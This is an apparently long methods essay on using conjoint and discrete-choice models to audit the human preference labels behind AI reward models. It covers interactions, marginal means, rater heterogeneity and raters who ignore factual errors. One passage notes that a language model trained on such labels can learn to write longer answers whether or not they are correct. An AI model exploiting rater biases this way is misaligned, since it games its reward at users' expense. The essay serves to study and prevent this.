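| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 9.94 | −13.25 | HK$849 |

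Gemini's weight on club access was five times Llama's, but its implied willingness to pay for it was less than half as much. Gemini's weights are large mainly because its choices were so consistent. Ranking the three models by weight alone would reverse their order by willingness to pay.

The paired responses in an existing preference dataset differ in hundreds of unrecorded ways, and the choice model treats all of these differences as noise. Coefficients fitted to such data therefore tend to be smaller than those from a controlled experiment, even when the raters are the same.

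The auditor can test whether the two datasets differ only in noise by fitting one model to both, with a shared set of weights and a single factor that scales all of them in the second dataset. This joint model has six parameters (five weights and the factor), while fitting the datasets separately takes ten. If twice the difference in log-likelihood between the separate and joint fits exceeds 9.5, the 5% threshold for four extra parameters, the two groups probably have different priorities.

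### Interactions

To let the value of bullets depend on length, the auditor adds a column that multiplies formatting by length. Suppose the true weight of bullets is 0.10 at 100 words, 0.25 at 200 and 0.40 at 400 (invented numbers). The regression would estimate a weight of 0.10 for bullets at 100 words and an interaction of 0.15 per doubling of length.

The 0.10 is the weight of bullets only for responses of 100 words, where the number of doublings is zero, though it is commonly misread as their overall weight. The interaction term is the product of bullets and doublings within each response, subtracted between the two responses. Another common mistake is to multiply the differences between the responses instead. If both responses are bulleted but one has 400 words and the other 100, the correct value is 2 − 0 = 2, while multiplying the differences gives zero.

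Five attributes form ten pairs. Testing each pair for an interaction at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time if the tests were independent and no interactions existed. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) compares several remedies in simulations, including corrections for multiple tests, regressions that set most interactions to zero, and Bayesian models. An auditor who suspects specific interactions should write them down before testing and test only those.

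The opposite error is to treat a nonsignificant interaction as proof that no interaction exists. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences on AI regulation, justifies its additive model on the grounds that it found no significant interactions. That is weak support unless the study was large enough to detect the interactions that would matter.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, handled this better. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices each between hiring systems. The systems differed in several ways, including how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants and whether rejected applicants could get a human review. If people value the review only because it corrects mistakes, it should matter more when mistakes are common. The researchers decided in advance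 to treat a change of up to 5 percentage points in the review's effect as negligible when the error rate rose from 10% to 30%. The 90% confidence interval for the change was entirely within that bound, and would also have been within a bound of 3 points. This is evidence that any interaction is small, which a nonsignificant result alone doesn't provide.

Whether an interaction exists can also depend on the scale used to measure it. A bullet weight of 0.25 always adds the same amount to utility, but it raises a 50% win rate to 56% and an 88% win rate only to 90%. An auditor should therefore name the scale on which an interaction appears.

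### Predicting choices the model has not seen

Adding interactions always improves a model's fit to the data it was fitted on, even if the interactions are spurious. A fairer test is to fit the model on some of the data and predict the rest. The held-out data should consist of whole prompts or whole raters, because if comparisons on the same prompt appear in both parts, a model can score well by learning that prompt's peculiarities.

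If pairs in the invented audit have random levels, even a model with exactly the right weights would predict only about 65% of choices, because the choices are noisy. An auditor who expected 90% would wrongly reject it. Its McFadden's pseudo-R², which measures how much including the attributes improves the log-likelihood, would be about 0.10. Reusens and colleagues reported values of 0.63 to 0.92 for their three language models, whose choices were far more consistent.

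Accuracy can also hide errors because it gives a correct prediction the same credit whether the model put the chance of winning at 51% or 99%. Log-loss distinguishes the two, so it is better for deciding whether an interaction belongs in the model. The auditor should also check calibration by grouping held-out pairs by predicted win rate. If responses with a predicted win rate of 70% win only 60% of the time, the weights are probably too large for the held-out data.

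As with McFadden's forecast for BART, good predictions don't prove that the individual weights are right.

### Effects in percentage points

Calculating the average marginal component effect (AMCE) does not require a choice model. If the researcher draws the attribute levels independently at random, the AMCE of bullets is the share of bulleted responses that raters chose minus the share of plain responses they chose.

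Each of those shares is a marginal mean, the probability that raters choose a response with a given level, averaged over everything else. Marginal means average 50% when raters pick one of two responses and all levels are equally common. With random levels, the invented weights imply these values:

| Level | Marginal mean | AMCE | Reference level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No factual error | 59% | +18 points | One error |
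| 200 words | 50% | +9 points | 100 words |
| 400 words | 59% | +18 points | 100 words |
| Warm and agreeing | 54% | +8 points | Neutral |
| Bulleted | 53% | +5 points | Plain |
| Admits uncertainty | 48% | −4 points | Does not admit it |

When only one response in a pair is correct, it wins 68% of the time. The 59% for correct responses is lower because it averages over all pairs, and in half of them the two responses don't differ in correctness.

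Marginal means are safer than AMCEs for comparing groups of raters, because an AMCE depends on its reference level. Suppose one group's marginal means for 100, 200 and 400 words are 41%, 50% and 59%, and another's are 47%, 47% and 56%. Compared with 100 words, the effect of 200 words is +9 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the groups seem to disagree. Compared with 400 words, it is −9 points in both, so they seem to agree. Marginal means show the difference between the groups at every length. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* uses marginal means for its main results and puts the AMCEs in a supplement.

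AMCEs suit an auditor who wants to report an attribute's average effect with few assumptions. The auditor still needs the choice model's weights to calculate exchange rates between attributes or predict the result of a particular comparison. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt found that cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised the chance of choosing a system by 28.5 percentage points, and that involving a human raised it by 27.2 points. They note that such comparisons put the effects on a common scale but don't give rates of substitution.

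Acharya and colleagues suggest checking the fitted logit model by comparing the AMCE it implies for each attribute with the one from simple subtraction. If the model is right, the two should match. If the model implied 18 points for correctness but subtraction gave 12, and chance couldn't explain the gap, the auditor should look for a missing interaction. In their three applications, the two estimates were nearly identical.

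An attribute can affect choices even when its AMCE is near zero. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that researchers often conclude from a narrow interval around zero that an attribute is irrelevant, when the interval shows only that the average effect is weak. Raters who like warmth in correct answers and dislike it equally in wrong ones would produce such an interval.

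### Does a positive effect mean that most raters agree?

Raters' opposite preferences can also cancel or outweigh each other. In 2022, the political scientists Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik argued that researchers were misreading AMCEs as evidence of what majorities want. An AMCE combines the direction and intensity of people's preferences, so a small group with strong preferences can outweigh a larger group with mild ones.

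The invented 56% win rate for bullets in the original audit could arise even if most raters prefer plain text. Suppose 40% of raters like bullets, with a weight of 1.4, and 60% mildly dislike them, with a weight of −0.4. Between otherwise identical responses, the first group chooses the bulleted one 80% of the time and the second group 40%, so it wins 56% of the time overall. A single logit weight fitted to these choices would be 0.25, which also hides the split between the groups.

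Bansak and colleagues replied that the AMCE measures something different and often more useful. In an election, it gives an attribute's effect on a candidate's expected share of the vote, whatever form the voters' preferences take. The intensity of preferences matters to that share because candidates differ in many ways at once, and a preference too weak to change anyone's vote has no effect on the result. Almost all raters might prefer curly quotation marks to straight ones without ever choosing a response for that reason. Ordinary average treatment effects also depend on the size of individual effects, so a drug can help patients on average while making most of them slightly worse.

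Both sides are right about the mathematics, and they agree that a positive AMCE doesn't establish a majority preference. The remaining question is which quantity a study needs. Acharya and colleagues show that the two quantities can differ greatly in practice. They reanalyzed an experiment on political candidates and estimated that 83% of respondents preferred female candidates, although the average effect of gender was close to zero. That estimate relies on an additive utility model in which preferences vary with respondents' recorded characteristics.

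The average is useful for an audit because developers usually train a reward model on all raters' labels together. Abramson and colleagues proved that, with uniform and independent attributes, the AMCE is proportional to a difference in Borda scores. The Borda rule gives an option one point for each alternative that a voter ranks below it. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) describes Borda as the method of choice in preference learning, so intensity affects reward models much as it affects the AMCE. In the example, a reward model would learn to favor bullets. The auditor can warn the developer about this, but would need rater-specific weights to claim that "raters prefer bullets".

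### Averaging over realistic responses

An AMCE also depends on the mix of responses in the experiment. If bullets help more in long responses, their average effect is larger in an experiment with many long responses. With the invented interaction, adding bullets to one of two otherwise identical responses raises its win rate by 2.5 points at 100 words, 6.2 at 200 and 9.9 at 400. The average effect is 6.2 points if the three lengths are equally common. It is 8.8 points in the developer's dataset if 80% of the responses there have 400 words and 10% have each of the shorter lengths.

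De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found that 88% of the conjoint articles they reviewed in political science journals gave every level of an attribute the same probability. They reanalyzed one such experiment, in which 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of candidates. Among candidates for Congress, being a woman had almost no average effect (−0.09 percentage points). When de la Cuesta and colleagues weighted the profiles to resemble actual members of Congress, they found that Republican women had a disadvantage and Democratic women had an advantage. The original average relied on many combinations of party and policy that hardly exist among real politicians.

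They propose two solutions. The first is to draw the profiles from the target distribution, so that realistic combinations appear more often. If the researcher knows only how frequent each attribute's levels are, the attributes can be drawn independently at those frequencies, provided that no interaction involves three or more attributes. The second is to run the experiment with equal frequencies, fit a model with all two-way interactions, and average its coefficients using the target frequencies. This works with data already collected, but the estimates are less precise.

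For an audit, the target population is usually the responses in the developer's preference dataset. Drawing profiles from that dataset would bring back its correlations between attributes, so it seems better, if the budget allows, to show attribute levels equally often and then reweight the results. Training also changes the target population. Bullets help most in longer responses, so if a language model learns to write longer ones, an average calculated for the old responses may underestimate the later effect of bullets.

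Logit weights are less sensitive to the mix of responses, as long as the model includes the interactions that matter. If the model omits the interaction between bullets and length, its single weight for bullets depends on the lengths in the experiment.

### A taste for length or an inference from it

If the experiment is sound and the weight on length is clearly positive, raters choose longer responses more often even when the claims are the same. They may enjoy longer answers, or they may take length as a sign that the writer knows the subject.

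Economists make a similar distinction about discrimination. As de la Cuesta and colleagues explain, voters who dislike having women in office will reject female candidates whatever else they know about them. Other voters may use gender to guess a candidate's experience or policies, and this bias should disappear once they have that information. Some researchers therefore attribute any effect that remains in a detailed conjoint profile to taste.

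That reasoning is weaker for AI responses. A conjoint table tells people each candidate's experience, but a rater who reads two correct responses may not know that both are correct, and can still use length as a clue to correctness.

To separate the two explanations, the auditor can show raters a reliable fact-check of both responses in a random half of the tasks. If the length weight falls from 0.40 to 0.15 (invented numbers), much of the original weight probably came from guesses about accuracy. But the fact-check may also make choices more or less noisy, which would change every weight. The auditor should therefore check whether the length weight also fell relative to the weight of an attribute that the fact-check shouldn't affect, such as tone.

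The remedy depends on why raters prefer longer answers. Raters who use length as a clue to accuracy need better ways to check facts, particularly because length becomes a less reliable clue once a language model learns to write long answers whether or not they are correct. If raters simply like long answers, fact-checking won't change their choices, and the developer has to decide whether the model should satisfy that preference.

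## Allowing for raters who want different things

The choice models so far give every rater the same weights, which can hide a split like the earlier one over bullets. Suppose that 40% of the raters in the invented audit like a response to admit uncertainty (a weight of +1) and the other 60% dislike it (a weight of −1). When two responses differ only in this attribute, the first group picks the one that admits uncertainty 73% of the time and the second group 27% of the time. Overall, the response that admits uncertainty wins 45% of comparisons, and a logit model with a single weight for all raters estimates that weight at −0.19.

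That is almost the same as the −0.20 in the original audit, which looked like a mild dislike. But no rater here has a mild view, so a language model trained on the pooled labels would learn a preference that none of them holds.

### Drawing the weights from a distribution

The mixed logit model treats each rater's weights β as a draw from a distribution f(β). If z is the list of attribute differences in a pair and σ is the logistic function, the probability that the first response wins is the usual logit probability averaged over that distribution:

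P = ∫ σ(βᵀz) f(β) dβ

When a rater makes several choices, the model multiplies their probabilities together before averaging, because the same β lies behind all of them.

This integral rarely has a simple formula, so researchers often use simulated maximum likelihood. The software draws several hundred sets of weights from a trial distribution, calculates how probable each rater's choices are under each set, and averages the results. It then adjusts the distribution's mean and spread to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The main alternative, hierarchical Bayes, estimates the distribution and each rater's weights together. *Optimizing B2B Product Offers with Machine Learning, Mixed Logit, and Nonlinear Programming* (2023) uses it to estimate how each customer responds to discounts and contract lengths.

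McFadden and Kenneth Train showed in 2000 that a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model, but only if the distribution of weights is flexible enough. Researchers usually pick a standard distribution. A lognormal gives every rater a weight of the same sign, so it would rule out the disagreement in the example. A normal with the true mean and variance would give 42% of raters a weight above zero, which is nearly right, but it would also give 38% a weight between −0.5 and 0.5, where no rater in the example has one.

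### Sorting raters into classes

A latent class model assumes that raters fall into a few classes, each with its own weights. Researchers often fit it by expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. The first calculates how likely each rater is to belong to each class. For example, if a rater picks the response that admits uncertainty in four out of five pairs, and a rater in the class that favors such responses is 20 times as likely to make those choices as a rater outside it, the probability of belonging to that class rises from 40% to 93%. The second step refits each class's weights, counting each rater's choices in proportion to these probabilities, and updates the class sizes.

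Adding classes always improves the fit, so the auditor needs a penalty for complexity. The Bayesian information criterion adds ln(n) per parameter to minus twice the log-likelihood, and the auditor picks the model with the lowest total. With five attributes, adding a second class adds six parameters (five weights and a class size). If n is 200 raters, the second class must raise the log-likelihood by at least 16. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) instead estimates the number of groups along with their sizes and tastes, in data that include Japanese adults' ratings and rankings of sushi.

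Expectation-maximization can settle on a poor solution if it starts from a bad guess, so the auditor should run it from many starting points. More seriously, the model can produce classes even when none exist. If tastes vary smoothly, it may divide the range into two or three "types". In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) train a separate language model for each class. They concede that real preferences most likely lie on a continuum, but defend types as a standard approximation.

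### Choosing among three or more responses

In a logit model, the odds of choosing response A over B depend only on A and B. This is Luce's axiom, now usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It has no effect on a single choice between two responses, but it matters when raters see three.

Let A be a confident response and B one that admits uncertainty. Across the two invented groups, the odds of A over B are 1.20. Suppose a third response, C, matches B in every attribute. The single logit predicts that adding C keeps the odds at 1.20 and gives A 38% of the choices. With the two groups, the odds rise to 1.38 and A gets 41%, because B and C compete mainly for the raters who prefer admitted uncertainty.

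Rankings raise the same issue. The Plackett-Luce model, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026) describe in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, treats a ranking as a series of logit choices in which the rater picks the best response, then the best of the rest. Fitted with one set of weights for all raters, it predicts that those who put B first will place C above A 45% of the time. The true figure is 53%, because 57% of the raters who put B first belong to the group that likes admissions.

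Pairwise labels don't remove the problem if the dataset as a whole contains more than two responses to a prompt. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of rater:

| | Utility to type A | Utility to type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Response 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When the data include only responses 1 and 2, direct preference optimization ranks response 2 slightly higher. Adding response 3, which is nobody's favorite, puts response 1 ahead. Both types of rater prefer response 1 to response 3, but type A slightly prefers response 3 to response 2.

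Comparisons also understate strong feelings. In another of the paper's examples, 90% of raters slightly prefer one response and 10% find it deeply offensive. Its average utility is lower than the other response's, but it still wins 56% of comparisons, because the offended raters can do no more than reject it every time.

### What one choice per rater can reveal

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one pairwise choice per rater can't identify the distribution of weights, even with infinitely many raters. If half the raters have weights β and half have −β, every response wins 50% of the time, whatever β is. The proof assumes logit noise and a utility that is a weighted sum of known features.

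More generally, such data show only how many more raters have a given set of weights than have the exact opposite set. The invented raters therefore make the same choices about uncertainty as a population in which 20% dislike admissions of it (a weight of −1) and 80% are indifferent.

"Opposite" here means opposite on every attribute. If all raters are known to prefer correct answers, no rater has the opposite weights, and pairs that differ in both correctness and honesty can separate the two populations. An auditor who doesn't know the attributes can't use this solution. The table compares it with two others, assuming that every rater has a correctness weight of 0.80. The last column gives the number of raters needed to tell the populations apart with 80% power, if everything else about them is known.

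| Data from each rater (invented) | Result measured | Divided raters | Mostly indifferent raters | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair differing in honesty | Response admitting uncertainty wins | 45.4% | 45.4% | No number is enough |
| One pair differing in honesty and correctness | Correct response admitting uncertainty wins | 61.3% | 64.2% | About 2,200 |
| One choice from A, B and C | Confident response wins | 40.8% | 38.2% | About 2,800 |
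| Two pairs differing in honesty | Rater chooses the same way twice | 60.7% | 52.1% | About 260 |

Chidambaram and colleagues recommend giving raters three options, relying on a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues. The theorem requires that the distribution of tastes doesn't have extremely heavy tails, that the responses shown don't depend on the rater's tastes, and that the features vary continuously around zero. The second condition may fail on public websites, where users write their own prompts. The third fails for attributes with two levels, such as correctness in the invented audit, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an audit can recover a distribution of any shape. A model with two or three classes needs much less from the data.

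They also tested the idea on simulated people with three personality types, two of them exact opposites. With one choice per person, the models for the opposite types correctly predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of preferences after training on choices between two options, and 58.4% each after training on choices among three. Models trained with the true types known reached 76.0% and 77.3%, so adding a third option improved the predictions but left most of the gap in accuracy.

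Repeated choices are the better solution for an audit. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a rater's weights can be calculated from the rater's choice probabilities on enough different pairs, with at least one pair per weight. They consider this impractical for a reward model with a huge number of features, but an audit has only five attributes.

### Separating taste from noise

Repeated choices also help measure noise. A rater's stable leaning on a pair is their average choice, scored +1 for one response and −1 for the other. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that the rate at which two raters disagree, minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier choice, equals half the variance of these leanings across raters. In the invented example, two raters disagree 49.6% of the time and a single rater disagrees with their own earlier choice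 39.3% of the time, a gap of 10.3 points. The gap would be zero if every rater were flipping a coin.

The formula assumes that the repeated choices are independent apart from the rater's leaning. Raters who remember their first answer will seem to have stronger leanings than they do, so it helps to put other tasks between the repeats. Saravanan and colleagues add that a forced choice hides ties, and that the only way to measure how common they are is to let raters abstain or declare a tie.

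A stable difference between raters may reflect care rather than taste, since some people are consistently more careful than others. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply all of a rater's weights by a reliability factor. A positive factor can shrink a preference but can't reverse it, so raters whose weights on honesty reliably have opposite signs have different tastes. When the signs agree, one latent class may just be noisier than another, so the auditor should compare their exchange rates, as with two datasets. Liu and colleagues also warn that a rater may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others, which a single factor can't represent.

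### How many choices each rater must make

Fitting a separate model to each rater works badly when each rater makes few choices. Salvadé and Hillel (2025), in *Functional effects models*, note that the estimates are then inconsistent, so recruiting more raters doesn't fix them.

The most efficient balanced design for the invented audit needed about 515 choices to estimate all five weights with a standard error of 0.1. If one rater makes n choices, the standard error for that rater is roughly 0.1 × √(515/n). The precision needed depends on how much raters differ. The weights on uncertainty have a standard deviation of 0.98 across raters. The weights on length, in the earlier example where raters split evenly between 0.20 and 0.60, have a standard deviation of 0.20.

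| Choices per rater (invented audit) | Standard error | Reliability, uncertainty | Reliability, length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.51 | 79% | 13% |
| 50 | 0.32 | 90% | 28% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 95% | 44% |
| 200 | 0.16 | 97% | 61% |

Reliability is the share of the variance in raters' estimated weights that reflects real differences between them. To reach 80% reliability, each rater must make about 20.6/s² choices, where s is the standard deviation of the true weights. This works out to about 21 choices for the weight on uncertainty and 515 for the weight on length. Both figures are approximate, particularly the one for uncertainty.

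About 20 choices per rater are therefore enough to detect strong, opposed tastes, but detecting ordinary differences takes hundreds. Hierarchical Bayes makes the individual estimates more accurate by pulling them toward the population average. But with 20 choices, an estimated length weight would move about 87% of the way to that average, so it would mostly reflect other raters' tastes. An auditor who needs only the population distribution can use far fewer choices per rater, as in the example with two choices each.

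### Comparing groups of raters

Auditors can also compare groups defined in advance, such as age bands. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* describes a standard test that compares a model with the same effects for everyone to one whose effects differ by group, testing all the differences at once. Comparing five attributes across four age bands involves 15 differences, so testing each separately would often produce false positives, as it does with interactions.

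Even the joint test can produce too many false positives when there are many groups and few respondents. When researchers know little about which effects exist, earlier simulations that the paper reviews favored adaptive shrinkage, which pulls weakly supported estimates toward zero.

Salvadé and Hillel use machine learning to predict each person's weights from demographic details, even for people who haven't made any choices yet. But demographics may have little to do with taste. If every age band contains the same 40–60 split over admitted uncertainty, each band will have a weight of −0.19, and raters will appear to agree.

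### Training language models on divided preferences

Direct preference optimization assumes that all choices respond equally sharply to a difference in reward. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, replace this fixed sensitivity with a distribution, either lognormal or gamma. They measured how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred each trained model's responses to those of the same model before preference training. These are the results for Pythia-2.8B, a small open model:

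| Training data | Fixed sensitivity | Lognormal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| Community Alignment | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |

The gamma version gained 11.2 points on PRISM, which has diverse raters, but lost 11.1 on HH-RLHF. With another small model, Llama-3.2-1B, neither version gained more than 3 points on PRISM. The judge was a language model, so the results don't show that the raters themselves would be happier.

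For an audit, the larger limitation is that sensitivity is always positive. The method can represent raters who agree on which response is better but differ in how strongly they prefer it, so it can't represent the two groups who disagree about uncertainty. It also doesn't account for which rater made each choice, so some of the variation it finds may come from the prompts.

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does allow opposite preferences. It trains several reward models together and weights them according to the prompt. The paper also proves that a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that no amount of data can remove when the groups' average choice probabilities differ. On RPR, a dataset with criteria such as humor and scientific rigor, the best of these reward models for each criterion averaged 92.1% accuracy, against 65.9% for a single reward model. That comparison favors *MiCRo*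 because it picks the best model using the test results. Accuracy was 82.2% when a small network, trained on 50 examples per criterion, set the weights.

Shen and colleagues made their training data by pooling labels for different criteria. Their "subpopulations" are therefore closer to criteria than to groups of people, and the experiment doesn't show that the method can discover types of rater.

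The most direct test of individual preferences is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which re-recruited 530 PRISM participants two years after they had rated responses. Each compared four models without knowing which was which. In the first round, participants chose a generic Llama model with 8 billion parameters 22.0% of the time, a version trained on everyone's ratings 28.5%, a version that also learned a short numerical code for each person 31.8%, and a model given a written description of the person 17.7%.

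Most of the benefit therefore came from training on the pooled ratings. After longer conversations, participants rated the individual version only 1.46 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale, and they did not rank either version first significantly more often. Length explains part of the advantage over the generic model, since both trained versions wrote longer answers and each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. The two trained versions' first answers were about equally long, so length doesn't explain the gap between them.

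This small gain could mean that people mostly want the same things from a chatbot, or that PRISM's roughly 46 ratings per person are too few to learn individual tastes. Kirk and colleagues point out that the pooled version may also have adapted to people indirectly, because people with different preferences tend to ask different questions.

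## Detecting raters who ignore an attribute

Some raters may ignore one or more attributes when they choose, which choice modelers call attribute non-attendance. In an audit, this matters most when the attribute is correctness, because a reward model can't learn to avoid errors from raters who ignore them. How the developer should respond depends on why the raters ignored the errors.

### What a single weight can hide

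In the invented audit, the correct response wins 69% of the pairs that differ only in correctness, which gives a weight of 0.80. Suppose 40% of the raters ignore correctness. They pick the correct response half the time, so they contribute 0.4 × 50 = 20 of the 69 percentage points. The other 60% must contribute the remaining 49 points, so they pick the correct response in 49/60, or about 82%, of their pairs. Their weight on correctness is ln(0.8167/0.1833) = 1.49.

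The same 0.80 could therefore describe raters who all care moderately about errors, or a majority who care nearly twice as much and a minority who ignore them. If each rater judges only one such pair, the auditor can't tell these cases apart however many raters there are, as with the raters divided over admissions of uncertainty. Pairs that differ in several attributes help a little. The short correct answer beats the long, bulleted wrong one 44% of the time in the first case and 47% in the second. But detecting that gap would take about 2,000 comparisons even if the auditor knew every other weight exactly, and a small mistake in those weights could produce the same gap.

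Repeated choices are the better solution here too. Suppose each rater judges ten pairs that differ only in correctness:

| Correct responses chosen, out of ten | Every rater has a weight of 0.80 | 40% ignore correctness, 60% have a weight of 1.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 17% of raters | 26% of raters |
| 6 to 8 | 70% | 48% |
| 9 or 10 | 13% | 26% |

The average is about seven in both columns, but the split population has more raters at the extremes. About 35 raters would be enough to tell the two populations apart with 80% power.

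### Three reasons for ignoring an error

In the Stonehenge example, the wrong response says that most of the smaller stones came from Ireland. A rater whose choices are unaffected by this error may never have read the sentence. Another may have read it without realizing it was false. A third may have known that the stones came from Wales and preferred the response anyway. All three have a weight of zero on correctness, but the first needs more time or shorter responses, and the second needs a way to check facts. Neither remedy would change the third rater's choices, so the developer would need clearer instructions or different raters.

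An auditor can separate these causes by showing raters the same pairs in one of three displays, assigned at random. The first has no markings. The second highlights the sentence about the stones' origin in both responses, without comment. The third also marks the false sentence as false. Suppose the 40% consists of 15% who skip the sentence, 15% who read it but miss the error, and 10% who don't care. Suppose also that anyone who starts to take the error into account gives it a weight of 1.49, as the other raters do.

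| Display (invented) | Raters who take the error into account | Win rate of the correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 69% |
| Sentence highlighted | 75% | 74% |
| Sentence highlighted and marked false | 90% | 78% |

The rise from 69% to 74% comes from raters who had skipped the sentence, and the rise to 78% from those who had missed the error. Detecting the first rise would take about 1,400 independent comparisons per display. The auditor can't tell from the 78% alone how many raters don't care about the error, because the figure would be the same if every rater gave the error slightly less weight. To find out, the auditor again needs several choices from each rater, to see who still chooses at random when the error is marked.

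Highlighting may suggest to raters that the developer wants them to care about errors, and some will comply. The auditor should also collect evidence that doesn't depend on highlighting. After their last comparison without highlighting, raters can answer a question about what a response said, with the text hidden. They then see the response again and try to find any false claim in it. Finally, they judge a few pairs with the errors marked.

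| Cause | Remembers the sentence | Finds the error when asked to look | Choices when the error is marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not read the sentence | No | Often | Favor the correct response |
| Read it but missed the error | Usually | Rarely | Favor the correct response |
| Saw the error and did not care | Usually | Usually | Still ignore the error |

Tasks that ask raters to mark errors have to come last because they prompt raters to look for errors. Some responses should contain no errors, or a rater who marks every sentence would seem good at finding them. The results are easier to interpret for groups than for individuals because people forget things they have read, and a rater who finds an error when told to look may not have noticed it while choosing.

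A simpler intervention is to remind people to consider every attribute. Kassie, Zeleke and colleagues tested such a reminder on 960 farm households in Ethiopia in *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics...?* In an audit, a reminder might get raters to read a sentence they would have skipped, but they still wouldn't know where the stones came from.

### Asking raters what they ignored

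Most research on non-attendance uses one of two measures. Stated non-attendance is what people say they ignored, and inferred non-attendance is what researchers infer from people's choices using a statistical model. In *Attribute Processing as a Behavioural Strategy in Choice Making*, Hensher (2012) quotes a question that researchers asked people about each choice: "Is any of the information shown not relevant when you make your choice?" People then clicked on the attributes that hadn't mattered.

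Asking raters which attributes they ignored takes little effort, but it suits tables of attributes better than written responses. Raters comparing two answers about Stonehenge don't see a box labeled "correctness". The auditor would have to ask whether they considered the facts, and paid raters have a reason to say yes. Asking after every choice would also draw their attention to the facts in the next one.

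Even an honest report of ignoring an attribute can be misleading. Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013), in *Attending to the Reasons for Attribute Non-attendance in Choice Experiments*, asked people why they had ignored attributes. Some said the attribute made no difference to them. Others said they had ignored it to make the choice easier, but their choices showed that they had not ignored it completely. A third group gave reasons closer to protest, which reveal almost nothing about what they value.

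The people in that study were German tourists choosing between Danish fishing sites. *Decision heuristic or preference?*, a study of health service managers, reports that between 13% and 84% of the tourists who ignored attributes did so because those attributes weren't important to them. A rater who says "I ignored the facts" may likewise be reporting a preference. If the auditor removes such raters and reports the weight of 1.49 as typical, the audit will overstate how much the raters care about correctness.

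### Inferring non-attendance from choices

The usual model for inferring non-attendance is the equality-constrained latent class model. Like latent class models of differences in taste, it divides raters into classes, but all its classes share one set of weights and differ only in which weights the model sets to zero. With five attributes there are 2⁵ = 32 possible classes, ranging from raters who consider all five attributes to those who consider none.

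Let β be the list of five weights and δ a list of five ones and zeros. A rater who ignores only correctness has δ = (0, 1, 1, 1, 1). Multiplying the two lists item by item, written β ∘ δ, gives that rater's effective weights. If π is the share of raters in each class c, the probability of one rater's whole series of choices is

P = Σ π(c) · Π P(choice t | β ∘ δ(c))

The product runs over the rater's choices and the sum over the classes.

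Estimating the share of raters for each of the 32 possible combinations of ignored attributes takes a lot of data. A common simplification is to assume that raters ignore each attribute independently, which leaves only five probabilities to estimate. That assumption is doubtful for raters who skip half the text, since they may miss both an error and an admission of uncertainty.

The model also gives each rater a probability of belonging to each class. In the invented split population, a rater who picks the correct response in nine out of ten pairs has a 2% chance of ignoring correctness. The chance is 30% for a rater who picks it seven times and 90% for one who picks it five times. Ten choices are therefore enough to classify some raters quite well, but not all of them.

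### How common it is and how much it changes results

*Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research* (Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead, 2026) summarizes three earlier reviews, mostly of studies in which people weigh environmental benefits against a cost. In a review of 32 articles, an average of 47% of people considered every attribute, 42% ignored at least one attribute other than cost, and 30% ignored the cost. The share who considered every attribute ranged from 6% to 100%. A review of 20 environmental studies found that between 60% and 90% of people ignored the cost. In the ten studies from the third review that allowed a clean comparison of willingness to pay, failing to account for ignored attributes made the estimates too high.

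Researchers still rarely check whether respondents ignore an attribute, which is called non-attendance. Hindsley and colleagues examined 70 choice experiments published in six environmental economics journals between 2021 and 2025. They state that three-fourths never mention non-attendance, although their table lists 48 such studies, or 69%. Non-attendance was a main part of the analysis in only two.

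They then reanalyzed two existing datasets with a simple version of the latent class model, which has one class of respondents who consider every attribute and another who consider none.

| | Restoring Sarasota Bay, Florida | Charter fishing trips, southeastern US |
|---|---|---|
| People | 906 | 485 |
| Share in the class that considers nothing | About 25% | 45% |
| Change in willingness to pay | 15–20% lower for all five improvements | 14–27% higher for three catch limits and 26% lower for a fourth; 38% higher for a captain with a known reputation; 20% lower for a full-day trip |

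Willingness to pay for an attribute is its weight divided by the weight of cost, so whether it rises or falls depends on which weight grows by a larger percentage. In the Sarasota data, accounting for non-attendance raised the weight on the tax by 50% and the other weights by 20–28%, so willingness to pay fell for every attribute. In the fishing data, the weight on the fee rose by 57%, but the weights on the captain's reputation and three of the catch limits rose more, so willingness to pay for those attributes increased.

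An audit's exchange rates can rise or fall for the same reason. Each row of the next table gives the same win rates as the original audit for two responses that differ only in correctness, or only in length, where one is twice as long as the other. The weights are for the raters who consider the attribute.

| Who ignores what (invented) | Correctness | One doubling of length | Doublings that offset an error |
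|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ignores anything | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| 40% ignore correctness | 1.49 | 0.40 | 3.7 |
| 40% ignore length | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.2 |

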